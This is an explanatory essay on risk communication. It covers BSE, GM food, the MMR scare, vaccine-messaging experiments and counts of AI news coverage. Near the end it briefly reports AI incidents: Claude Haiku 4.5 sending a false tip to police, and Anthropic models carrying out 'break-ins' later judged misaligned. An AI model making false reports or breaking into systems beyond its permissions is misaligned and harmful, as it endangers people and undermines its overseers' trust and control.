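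The two researchers found that the main divide in the coverage was between newspapers that campaigned and those that did not, rather than between tabloids and broadsheets. When Tony Blair, the prime minister, said that he ate GM food himself, the Telegraph's headline was "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods", while the Mirror called him "The Prime Monster". Blair had better evidence than Gummer, but his remark resembled Gummer's hamburger demonstration, and by 1999 the public had seen Gummer's reassurance prove wrong.

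On February 12, the BBC's science correspondent was explaining on the radio to the presenter John Humphrys that, according to its supporters, genetically modified food was not like BSE because scientists knew a lot about food. Humphrys interrupted, "Well, they told us that about BSE". The correspondent could only answer that he was putting their argument. He had no short reply because listeners could not check whether the experts knew more this time.

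### What changed, and for how long

Supermarkets and food manufacturers quickly dropped GM ingredients, and farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially in Britain. In 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, but its maker, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and spring 2004. The governments of France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg announced in June 1999 that they would block approvals, so British newspapers had little responsibility for the halt.

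*The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) reports British attitudes to genetically modified food before, during and after the peak of coverage in spring 1999. Such data are unusual because researchers normally start asking questions only after a scare has begun. People's estimates of the risk rose with the coverage and fell afterwards, roughly as the theory of social amplification predicts. Their estimates of the benefits fell and did not recover, and their trust in food regulators did not change.

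These measurements are better than guessing from headlines, but they can't isolate the newspapers' effect, because readers in spring 1999 were also watching supermarkets withdraw products and politicians argue. The lasting fall in perceived benefit may be the most important result. A company or ministry that judged its success by the level of public fear would have concluded that the trouble was over, even though people now saw less reason to buy the product.

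In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?. An independent board ran it, with hundreds of meetings, and more than 37,000 people registered their views. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the organisers reported that people were "generally uneasy about GM", and that their concerns went beyond food safety. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* lists widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies among the findings. As its headline indicates, people who learned more tended to become more sceptical, which counts against the idea that opposition to a technology comes from ignorance.

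People who attend meetings about GM crops are not typical of the public. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reposted a BBC story whose headline was about the nation, although the story itself was about more than half of those who took part in the debate. The debate's official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, commissioned a separate survey of 1,363 people, who were interviewed at home, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that 36% of them opposed GM food. That is much less than the meetings suggested, although people who did not oppose it were not necessarily in favour. The evaluators called the debate innovative but found important flaws, and one complaint was that the organisers had too little time and money.

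Later safety reviews broadly supported the original reassurance. In 2010 the European Commission summarized more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than other foods. These conclusions apply to products that regulators have approved, not to future ones. They also leave open whether particular crops are good for wildlife or farmers.

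Gilland (2002), in *GM food*, describes how a Royal Society report that found no evidence of harm to human health still led to headlines such as "Fears for babies from GM milk". He blames the society for emphasising hypothetical worries to improve its public standing. This was an opinion piece, and his account of the society's motives is open to doubt, but the difficulty he describes is real. The lesson of BSE was to tell people what remains uncertain, but editors can then put that uncertainty in the headline.

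### How much of this was due to BSE?

Durant and Lindsey found that 13% of newspaper articles on GM food in the first half of 1999 also mentioned BSE or a related term. Before February the figure was 25%. They took this as strong confirmation that BSE had helped to cause the controversy over GM food. The figures show that journalists made the connection early, but not that readers rejected GM food because of it. The same share, 13%, mentioned organic food or farming.

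The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of mad cow disease from the effect of losing a choice. In the autumn of 1996, a few months after Dorrell's announcement in March, the British press reported that American soya was arriving in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Until then, shoppers could choose whether to buy GM tomato paste, which was labelled. Soya is used in so many processed foods that most people would soon be eating GM ingredients without choosing to. Sandman's work on coerced risks would have led readers to expect trouble from this even without mad cow disease. The tomato paste was received calmly, even after Dorrell's announcement, which also suggests that losing the choice mattered in its own right.

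Austrians turned against GM food even though their own government had not failed over beef. In April 1997, more than 1.2 million of them, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Austria did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001. The comparison with Britain is only rough, because Austrians had read about the British scandal.

Some people also objected on ethical grounds, believing that moving genes between species was wrong whatever the risk. That cannot explain the whole reaction, because diabetics had been injecting insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s with little protest, and vegetarians had welcomed the cheese. People seem to have tolerated the technique when it gave them something they valued. The imported soya saved farmers time and money but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice. If a food has no benefit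 for the person eating it, even a tiny risk is not worth taking, and convincing people that it is safe still gives them no reason to buy it. The survey results from Frewer and colleagues fit this explanation well, since fear fell while the sense of benefit stayed low.

Concern about corporate power is harder to separate from BSE. Humphrys asked on air why Britain was rushing ahead, if not to "fatten the profits" of the chemical companies. Newspapers pursued the American firm Monsanto, as well as the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, over his links to biotechnology. Safety tests do not address complaints about who owns the seeds. *The politics of GM food* (1999), from the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, argued that science could not answer all the questions and that the regulators' remit was too narrow. *The origins of the debate*, from a book about GM Nation?, treats BSE as the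 most notable of several government and corporate failures behind the controversy.

BSE probably does more to explain why people gave so little weight to what ministers said in 1999 than why they objected to GM food in the first place. The finding that trust in regulators held steady through the GM controversy may mean that trust had little to do with the controversy, or that trust had already fallen so far after March 1996 that it could not fall much further.

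More detail about 1999 would not settle how much BSE shaped the GM dispute, because nobody can rerun the dispute in a country that never had BSE. The BSE case also can't be used to estimate how often reassurance fails. People remember it because the reassurance failed so badly, and they have forgotten most of the food worries that officials calmed correctly. We can also only guess whether a franker government would have kept the public's trust. If Gummer had said in 1990 that the risk looked small but that nobody could rule it out, he might have been more credible in 1996, or he might have destroyed the beef trade six years earlier. The case establishes only that sincere officials with expert advice can give a false reassurance for years, and that much of the damage can come from stating something true without the condition it depends on.

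### A press office for science

The House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology had commissioned Durant and Lindsey's study for a broader inquiry, and published its own report, *Science and Society*, in early 2000. The committee thought BSE and other episodes had badly shaken public confidence in scientific advice to government. It wanted scientists to hold a dialogue with the public instead of just correcting people's mistakes, and to become much more open with journalists.

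GM Nation? was an attempt at the dialogue, and the Science Media Centre was set up to deal with the journalists. The centre opened in London in 2002 and traces its origin to the Lords report. It was first housed at the Royal Institution, a scientific society whose director, Susan Greenfield, had complained on television during the controversy that the press had "whipped up such hysteria" over GM food. Australia opened a similar centre in 2005.

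The London centre keeps a list of scientists who are willing to talk to reporters. When a story breaks, its staff ask the relevant scientists for comments and email the replies to reporters, often within hours. If a journal has sent out a paper under embargo, the comments can be ready before publication. The staff also hold briefings where reporters question several experts at once. These practices are a direct response to the coverage of GM food in February 1999, when political journalists wrote more of the news than any other group of reporters and science correspondents wrote little of it.

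The centre gets its money from universities, research funders, scientific societies, publishers and companies. It has normally limited each donor to about 5% of its income, with exceptions for a few large public and charitable funders, so that no company could threaten it by withdrawing. Critics, including the sociologist David Miller, have replied that the cap does little if many donors want the same thing. Biotechnology firms and university plant scientists, for example, may both want the public to worry less about GM crops. The critics also say the centre promotes the outlook of established science and industry while looking neutral, and makes it easy for reporters to paste in quotations instead of investigating.

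There is some evidence of the centre's influence. Media researchers Andy Williams and Sanja Gajevic studied British press coverage of a dispute in 2006–08 over whether scientists should be allowed to create embryos combining human and animal material. They found that supporters of the research, with the centre's help, had run a strikingly successful publicity campaign and won largely favourable coverage. This shows that organised scientists can shape the news, but not that they misled anybody, since the favourable coverage may have been deserved.

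Fiona Fox, the centre's founding director, has argued in its defence that reporters are free to ignore what it sends, and that without it they would hear mainly from campaigners and company press officers. The comments do not always reassure, and experts often use them to criticise exaggerated claims for a new drug. The defenders' best example closely resembles the Pusztai affair. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a study reporting tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The centre sent out critical comments the same day, many of them about the small groups of rats and the use of a breed prone to tumours. The story attracted far less attention in Britain than Pusztai's had. The journal retracted the paper the following year, though another journal later republished it.

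The first experts to reply in that case were largely right. But distributing expert opinion quickly helps only if the opinion is sound, and it might not have helped with BSE. In 1989 the government's scientific working party, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. An office collecting expert comments before Gummer's hamburger in 1990 would probably have received many like that. The working party had added that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. The office's usefulness would have depended largely on whether reporters printed that warning too.

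## Vaccines: the MMR scare and experiments on open disclosure

British ministers had wrongly reassured the public about beef, but they were right that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) was safe. A false warning about the vaccine spread anyway, and vaccination fell. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how to talk about vaccines, so some explanations of the MMR scare can be checked against experimental evidence, which isn't possible for the beef scandal.

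In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in The Lancet with 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism. *Towards a better map* (Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, 2003) says the paper contained no evidence that MMR had caused either. But at a press conference, Wakefield said it would be safer to give children the three vaccines separately. His co-authors did not support this, and he had no data comparing separate vaccines with the combined one.

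The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off the register. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review that discusses the affair, describes fabricated data and undisclosed financial interests. It also cites a Danish study of 657,461 children that found no link between MMR and autism. Reporters in 1998 could not have known about the fraud, but they could have seen from the paper itself that its claims were limited.

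### What reporters told the public in 2002

Coverage peaked four years after the paper. In early February 2002 the BBC programme Panorama reported on Wakefield's latest research, and measles broke out in south London. Reporters also asked whether Prime Minister Tony Blair's baby son, Leo, had received the vaccine, and Blair said this was a private matter.

Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, of Cardiff University, tracked a sample of British newspapers and news programmes from late January to mid-September. *Journalists and jabs* (2004), a later paper by Speers and Lewis on the same project, counted 521 stories, 57% of them from the first month. Science or medical correspondents wrote only 20%. Seventy percent of the stories mentioned the supposed link with autism, but only a quarter mentioned Wakefield, so most of the audience heard the claim without learning that it came mainly from one researcher.

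Many reporters tried to be balanced. Half of the television reports and about a third of the broadsheet reports mentioned evidence that the vaccine was safe. But reporters rarely explained how much more evidence there was for its safety than against it. This is false balance, which means giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is very unequal.

Nearly all the medical experts supported MMR, so reporters often turned to parents for the opposing view. Of the parents they quoted, 67% were against the vaccine and 13% were for it, although about 84% of children were getting it at the time. A health official with national statistics had to answer a mother who believed the vaccine had harmed her child, and most viewers would have felt more sympathy for the mother.

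The beef scandal gave journalists a ready-made story about a lone scientist whom the government ignored. The News of the World wrote that "parents can remember ministers insisting British beef was safe". That was a fair reason to distrust ministers, but not the vaccine studies, which researchers in several countries had carried out. Blair's silence about whether Leo had had the jab let people guess that he had looked at the evidence and decided against it. Hargreaves and colleagues thought that, if Leo had had it, keeping this private was understandable for a parent but a mistake for public health.

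The Cardiff researchers also commissioned two surveys of just over 1,000 people each, in April and October 2002. Interviewers asked people in the street in ten towns and cities what the evidence on MMR and autism showed. The share who said there was equal evidence on both sides rose from 39% in April to 53% in October, while the share who thought the evidence favoured a link fell from 25% to 20%. In October, only 23% knew that the evidence pointed to no link.

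Speers and Lewis blame the balanced style of reporting, and the popularity of the "equal evidence" answer fits that explanation well. The rise between the two surveys is harder to interpret, because most of the coverage had appeared before the first one. Speers and Lewis suggest that the impression of two equal sides grew stronger as the story developed. People may also have forgotten the details over the summer and chosen the answer that sounded safest. Without a survey from before February 2002, nobody can tell how many people already thought the evidence was evenly divided.

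Among people who would choose MMR, 41% knew that the evidence suggested no link, compared with 20% of those who preferred three separate jabs. The difference could mean that false balance put people off MMR, or that people who already disliked the vaccine were readier to believe the evidence against it.

The public was stricter about such stories than many editors. Of those surveyed, 48% said that when a scientist contradicts the great majority, the media should wait until other studies confirm the claim, while 34% said the media should report it as news. Waiting would have worked well for MMR but badly for BSE, where the early warnings were right.

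### How much of the fall can coverage explain?

England's health service publishes the share of children who have had a first dose of MMR by their second birthday. Each year in the table ends in March.

| Year ending | Children vaccinated by age two |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 92% |
| 1998 | 91% |
| 1999 | 88% |
| 2001 | 87% |
| 2002 | 84% |
| 2003 | 82% |
| 2004 | 80% |
| 2006 | 84% |
| 2009 | 85% |
| 2012 | 91% |
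| 2014 | 93% |
| 2024 | 89% |

These figures lag behind parents' decisions. Doctors offered the first dose at 12 to 15 months, so the children who turned two in the year to March 2002 had been due for it between the spring of 2000 and the summer of 2001. Uptake among them was already down to 84%. The total fall was from 92% to 80%, so about two thirds of it came before the intense media coverage that the Cardiff researchers studied.

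Heavy news coverage of the MMR scare may well have worsened the fall in vaccine uptake. Speers and Lewis report that uptake dropped by about four points over the last quarter of 2002 and the first quarter of 2003. Children who turned two in early 2003 had been due for the vaccine in the first half of 2002, when news coverage was heaviest. Earlier news coverage could have caused the earlier fall, since newspapers had been writing about Wakefield since 1998, but the Cardiff study did not measure that.

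A local comparison provides better evidence than the national trend. The South Wales Evening Post ran a three-month campaign questioning MMR, and uptake in the area it served fell significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. Families inside and outside the newspaper's area heard the same national news, so the newspaper is a plausible cause of the difference. But the newspaper may also have campaigned because local parents were already worried.

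Denmark is a weaker case. Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between Media Coverage and Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccination Uptake in Denmark*, compared 1,622 news articles with 2 million vaccination records from 1997 to 2014. They found no significant correlation over the whole period. In the years just after Wakefield's paper, however, favourable coverage correlated with higher uptake.

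Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, and six colleagues, including Roozenbeek, reviewed the British figures for a House of Lords committee in April 2026. They concede in *Written Evidence* that the figures are not causal evidence, but say there is "no other known reason" for such a large drop. A good argument for their view is that many parents who refused MMR still accepted other childhood vaccines, as Speers and Lewis note, so trouble getting to a clinic can't have been the main cause.

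That argument shows that parents feared this particular vaccine, but the fear could have come from friends or a doctor as well as the news. spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008), a review of a book by the media researcher Tammy Boyce, reports her finding that parents trusted health professionals, friends and family more than the media. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* cites studies in which parents commonly blamed both adverse publicity and a lack of unbiased information from health professionals. Official reassurance seems to have done little. The government announced a big publicity campaign for MMR a year before media coverage peaked, and uptake kept falling.

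Uptake has fallen again since 2014 without a single scare like Wakefield's, which suggests that the media aren't to blame for every decline. In UK Parliament's *No time to lose to reverse the decline in childhood vaccination rates* (2026), the Lords committee says the recent decline has no single cause and blames much of it on inflexible booking systems and overstretched clinics. MMR uptake has fallen more than 30 times faster in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. Britain lost its measles elimination status in January 2026, and by October there had been more than 4,000 cases and three deaths.

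Fear of MMR probably explains most of the fall in vaccination around 2000, and the news must have been one of the main ways that people heard the claim that the vaccine caused autism. How much of the damage came from false balance is much harder to estimate. A newspaper might still have frightened some parents if it had reported the claim once and weighed the evidence correctly, or if it had merely repeated the words "MMR" and "autism" together for years.

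### Testing false balance directly

An experiment can separate these possibilities because researchers decide who reads what. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims against, one gave only the claims for, and the fourth was about something else.

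People who read the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the lower certainty. Readers seem to have assumed that when a reporter quotes two sides, experts really disagree. That assumption is sensible and usually right, but it failed here because the article's structure misrepresented expert opinion.

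The experiment supports the Cardiff researchers' explanation of their survey results, although it measured only the effect of a single article on what people said straight afterwards. Real audiences saw many stories over several years and could also ask their doctor.

Telling people how far experts agree can help counter the harm done by a false impression of disagreement. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a randomised experiment from 2015, found that it raised support for vaccines. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) also recorded whether people later got vaccinated. In a survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, about 90% trusted the Covid vaccines, but most of the public thought that only around half did. The researchers gave the true figure to a randomly chosen group within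 a sample of 2,101 people. Over the following nine months, vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than among the rest. The effect on any one person is small, but the message costs almost nothing to send.

### Corrections that seemed to backfire

Once a scare like MMR has spread, communicators mostly have to correct a belief that people already hold. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested ways of doing this on 1,759 American parents. They randomly gave each parent one of four messages based on government material, or an unrelated text as a control. One message explained that there was no evidence that MMR causes autism, another described the dangers of the diseases the vaccine prevents, a third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth told parents about a baby who nearly died of measles.

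None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The correction reduced the belief that vaccines cause autism, but among the parents with the least favourable view of vaccines, it also cut the share who said they would be very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%. The pictures of sick children increased belief in the autism link, and the story of the baby increased belief in serious side effects. Both frightening messages backfired, even though theories of fear appeals would have predicted success because the remedy was simple.

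The parents who reacted badly to the correction may have accepted it and then thought of other objections to vaccines to protect an opinion they cared about. This would explain why their factual belief and their intention to vaccinate moved in opposite directions. However, the result comes from a subgroup split between five conditions, and such estimates often shrink in replications.

Another theory was that corrections backfire because they repeat the myth, which makes it more familiar. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* describes a study in which most people who read a leaflet of flu vaccine myths and facts struggled to tell the two apart after 30 minutes. The study has never been published. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a 2017 experiment with 120 people, seemed to confirm the theory. A week after reading ten myths with ten matching facts, participants believed more strongly in a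 link between vaccines and autism than a control group who had read about other health topics.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, then repeated that experiment with the same materials and a larger sample of 380 people in Britain. They divided the participants among five groups and questioned them before the message, straight after it and a week later. They added a group who saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth, because this should have been the surest way to produce a backfire. No group came to believe the myths more, and the list of myths and facts reduced false beliefs. The pictures of sick children did not backfire this time either.

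With about 75 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only moderate or larger effects, so it does not rule out a small backfire. But its result fits the larger body of research that Ecker and colleagues review, where familiarity backfires hardly ever appear, even under conditions designed to produce them. Nyhan's finding about intentions is a different effect, and this experiment does not show whether it was real. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* describes a 2017 study that reused his correction. The correction slightly reduced belief in severe side effects but did not reduce belief in the autism link, the reverse of what Nyhan had found.

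The advice to avoid repeating a myth while correcting it was therefore premature. A journalist who explains clearly why a claim is false will probably do some good and is unlikely to do harm. But one correction probably won't change what sceptical parents do.

### Openness about real drawbacks

Communicating about Covid vaccines was harder than correcting a false claim of danger, because the vaccines had some real side effects, including very rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Health authorities had to decide how prominently to mention these side effects while people were dying of the disease.

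Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021). Some participants read a clear description of a vaccine with neutral or favourable facts, some read an equally clear one that included its drawbacks, and some read a vague one that played the drawbacks down and offered reassurance.

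Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance that hid the drawbacks did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, explains in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who sense a message is evasive suspect that someone is misleading them.

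A health authority may still be tempted to sacrifice some trust for a quick gain in uptake, if it can find a reassuring message that works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mentioning a side effect lowers uptake by three percentage points in the current campaign, and that the trust it builds raises uptake by one point in every later campaign. Openness would then make up the loss after three more campaigns, though in a pandemic some of the people who delay vaccination may die before then. The real numbers are unknown, because the experiments measured trust in a survey and did not follow people to their next vaccination.

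Treating lower acceptance only as a harm also assumes that everyone who hesitates is mistaken. Petersen points out that people who hesitate over a disclosed drawback have a reason, so officials can discuss it with them. Sometimes the reason is a good one. A young Dane who turned down the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 made the same judgment as the Danish authorities did in April. They decided that, with other vaccines available and few infections, the clots were reason enough to stop using it.

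Other trials found smaller drawbacks to openness. In April 2021, before Britain offered the Covid-19 vaccine to most people under 50, John Kerr and colleagues showed 2,928 adults one of three messages. One was a persuasive text adapted from the health service's website, according to the Communication Initiative, which summarises health research. The researchers compared it with messages that gave risks as well as benefits and disclosed how good the evidence was. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced information no less trustworthy. Those who started out neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted the balanced information slightly more. A persuasive campaign most needs to reach these people, and they seem to notice when someone is trying to persuade them.

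A German-language survey asked people directly what had put them off... 

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covered 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. People can be wrong about why they hold an opinion, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

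### Honest and misleading uncertainty

Stedtnitz et al. found that showing people the uncertainty in a hypothetical Covid vaccine's statistics did not reduce their belief in those statistics or their willingness to take the vaccine, although officials often fear that people will stop listening if they admit uncertainty. In the December 2020 experiment, which had 2,165 participants, some people saw only a single figure for how safe and effective the vaccine was. Others also saw a confidence interval, the range in which the true figure probably lies.

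The researchers then told participants that the vaccine had turned out worse than expected, though still within the range. The bad news damaged confidence less among people who had seen the range beforehand. Giving a range helps only if it is wide enough to include the bad news. Officials may then only have to report where in the range the result fell, instead of having to explain why a single number was wrong.

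A more recent experiment shows how a statement of uncertainty can mislead. Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, told the public that vaccines and autism were not linked. Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* reports that the CDC then changed its website to say that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

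In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Böhm and colleagues randomly assigned 2,989 American adults to see the old wording, the new wording or neither. People who read the new wording thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to get vaccinated. According to LISAvienna, an Austrian life science organisation, they also trusted the CDC less and agreed more with typical science-denial arguments.

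The new sentence is true in a narrow sense, because no study can rule out every possible effect in every child, but the same could be said of almost any medicine or food. Readers reasonably assume that an agency would mention such a possibility only if there were some evidence for it. The CDC therefore misled people by adding a doubt that the evidence did not support, much as beef officials had by leaving out an important one.

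The two experiments are compatible. The confidence interval showed people that the uncertainty was modest, but the CDC's sentence didn't indicate its size, so readers had to guess. A communicator who says "we can't rule it out" should add how hard researchers have looked and what they found.

### What carries over to AI

Vaccine communicators could point to studies of hundreds of thousands of children and to nearly unanimous agreement among doctors. No comparable study exists for the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and experts disagree about the danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 38% to 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An article quoting one worried and one unworried researcher would represent the opinions in this survey fairly well,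 although the same approach would have misrepresented the evidence on MMR.

Reporters still have to decide claim by claim whether to present opposing views. Nobody disputes that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so giving equal room to someone who doubted it would be false balance. People do disagree about what the tip implies about more capable systems, so a single article may need to report the incident as fact and give two views on its implications.

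A journalist who overapplies the lesson of MMR could make the opposite mistake and treat a live dispute as settled, dismissing either the worried experts as mavericks or the unworried ones as friends of the industry. Checking how many experts agree is not enough to prevent this. The government's advisers on BSE agreed with one another, but they had little evidence. The consensus on MMR deserved more trust because many researchers had looked for harm in ways that should have found it if it existed. Reporters can apply the same test to AI by asking experts what evidence would change their minds and whether anyone has looked for it.

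The results on openness probably apply to AI incidents better than those on consensus, since they concern how people react to evasive messages. When people refuse a good vaccine, they and others may fall ill. By contrast, if a company's honesty about an incident makes people more careful about giving an AI agent access to their email, the company may lose business, but its customers are better off.

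An AI company usually can't give a confidence interval for the cause of an incident, but it can list the explanations it hasn't ruled out. Anthropic first attributed its models' summer break-ins to operational errors and later called the models' actions misaligned. If the result of the vaccine range experiment applies here, saying early on that the models' learned behaviour might also be a cause would have lessened the impact of the later news.

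Vaccine researchers could also tell whether a message had made people's beliefs more accurate, because they knew that MMR does not cause autism. Framing trials about AI can measure whether a message changes how worried people are about a catastrophe, but not whether it makes their beliefs more accurate.

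## What counts of AI news coverage show

Critics of AI news coverage make two seemingly contradictory complaints. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, thinks the press spreads panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalled that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, "the media was flooded with doomsday scenarios". The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024), argued that reporters mostly follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value.

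A content analysis tests both critics' claims better than examples do, because there are so many AI stories that anyone could find some to cite. Researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, sort them into fixed categories and count how many fall in each, as the Cardiff team did with stories about MMR.

### How researchers count

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five large American newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. From the 2,485 articles they found, they drew a random sample of 399 that preserved each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. Well over half of the articles came from the New York Times, so the results mostly describe that newspaper. The search would also include a story about running shoes "with artificial intelligence" but miss a report of a car crash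 that mentioned only "Autopilot".

Three graduate students then recorded each article's topic, its tone, the people it cited and any risks or benefits it mentioned. To check that they applied the categories the same way, the researchers compared their coding of 40 articles. Agreement averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Raw agreement between labelers can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times, with three workers for each paragraph. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether the text was optimistic or pessimistic. But optimistic coverage was two to three times as common as pessimistic coverage, so workers who guessed at random in those proportions would have agreed about 60% of the time.

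Fast and Horvitz also tested how many of the three workers should have to spot a particular fear before it counted, using fears about military AI. When one vote was enough, 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed all the false labels but lost 41% of the true ones. They chose one vote, so their counts of specific fears probably include a fair number of mistakes.

Computers can classify far more articles than people can. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to group 3,098 articles by their vocabulary, search them for words associated with particular risks, and estimate their tone. More recent studies use a language model to label each article. AlgorithmWatch's *How Not to* describes a failed attempt to do this with ChatGPT.

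Researchers can check a model's labels by first having people label a sample, then comparing the model's labels with theirs. When Allaham and colleagues did this for their study of 27 countries, two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, so the researchers kept only the six of the twelve categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases.

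### The evidence for hype

Older counts mostly support Nielsen. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016. In the newspapers Chuan and colleagues studied, 53% of articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48% mentioned a risk. Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, whose review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A Canadian study he cites found very few critical voices in the established media.

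His case rests even more on who supplies the stories. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Of the distinct sources reporters used, 33% came from industry and 17% from universities. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), changed the industry figure to 33% of *articles*. The two measures differ because one chief executive may appear in fifty articles and still count as one source. In the American sample, 65% of articles cited someone from business and 29% cited a scientist.

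Academics who appear in the news often have industry ties. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 65% of the mentions. In each country, ten people accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the academics had none. One British journalist said that once reporters find someone who "speaks well", they tend to stick with that person for too long.

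The imbalance does not prove that company money brings academics more attention, because technology firms also hire people who are already famous, as Brennen and colleagues point out. A mention also does not show that the person said anything favourable to the industry.

Nielsen co-wrote both British studies, and most of his evidence predates ChatGPT. A more basic problem is that favourable coverage may be deserved. Favourable coverage of the MMR vaccine was accurate, and an article praising an AI system that reads scans well may be too. To show that reporters are uncritical, researchers would have to check the articles' claims as well as their tone.

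### The evidence for panic

Weiss-Blatt relies on a later study of headlines, *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (2023). Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and gave each one a main theme.

| Theme of headline | Share |
|---|---|
| Impending danger | 37% |
| Explanation or product news | 26% |
| Something good AI can do | 13% |
| Something bad AI has done or could be used for | 11% |
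| Journalist's experiment with AI | 4% |
| Humour | 4% |
| Unclassified | 5% |

Weiss-Blatt quotes the 13%. Headlines about dangers and failures together outnumbered the positive ones by more than three to one, which supports her view that the coverage was gloomy. The count gives less support to her claim that the press was telling people "AI will kill us all". The danger category included "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" as well as a headline about "annihilation", so the 37% doesn't show how many headlines were about extinction. Roe and Perkins also gave no score for agreement between coders, which matters because telling a warning from an explanation often takes judgement.

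Their finding fits a broader trend. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo in which headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage had already been getting more negative for years. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo became more critical over about a decade. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. In the New York Times, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, although Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of that fear in thirty years.

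The study of 27 countries measures more directly how much the press writes about extinction. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them. Half of those 16,312 articles mentioned what the researchers called societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. A third mentioned legal risks or threats to people's rights, and 7% mentioned existential risks, including human extinction and loss of control. The articles that mentioned existential risks made up about 3% of all the articles collected.

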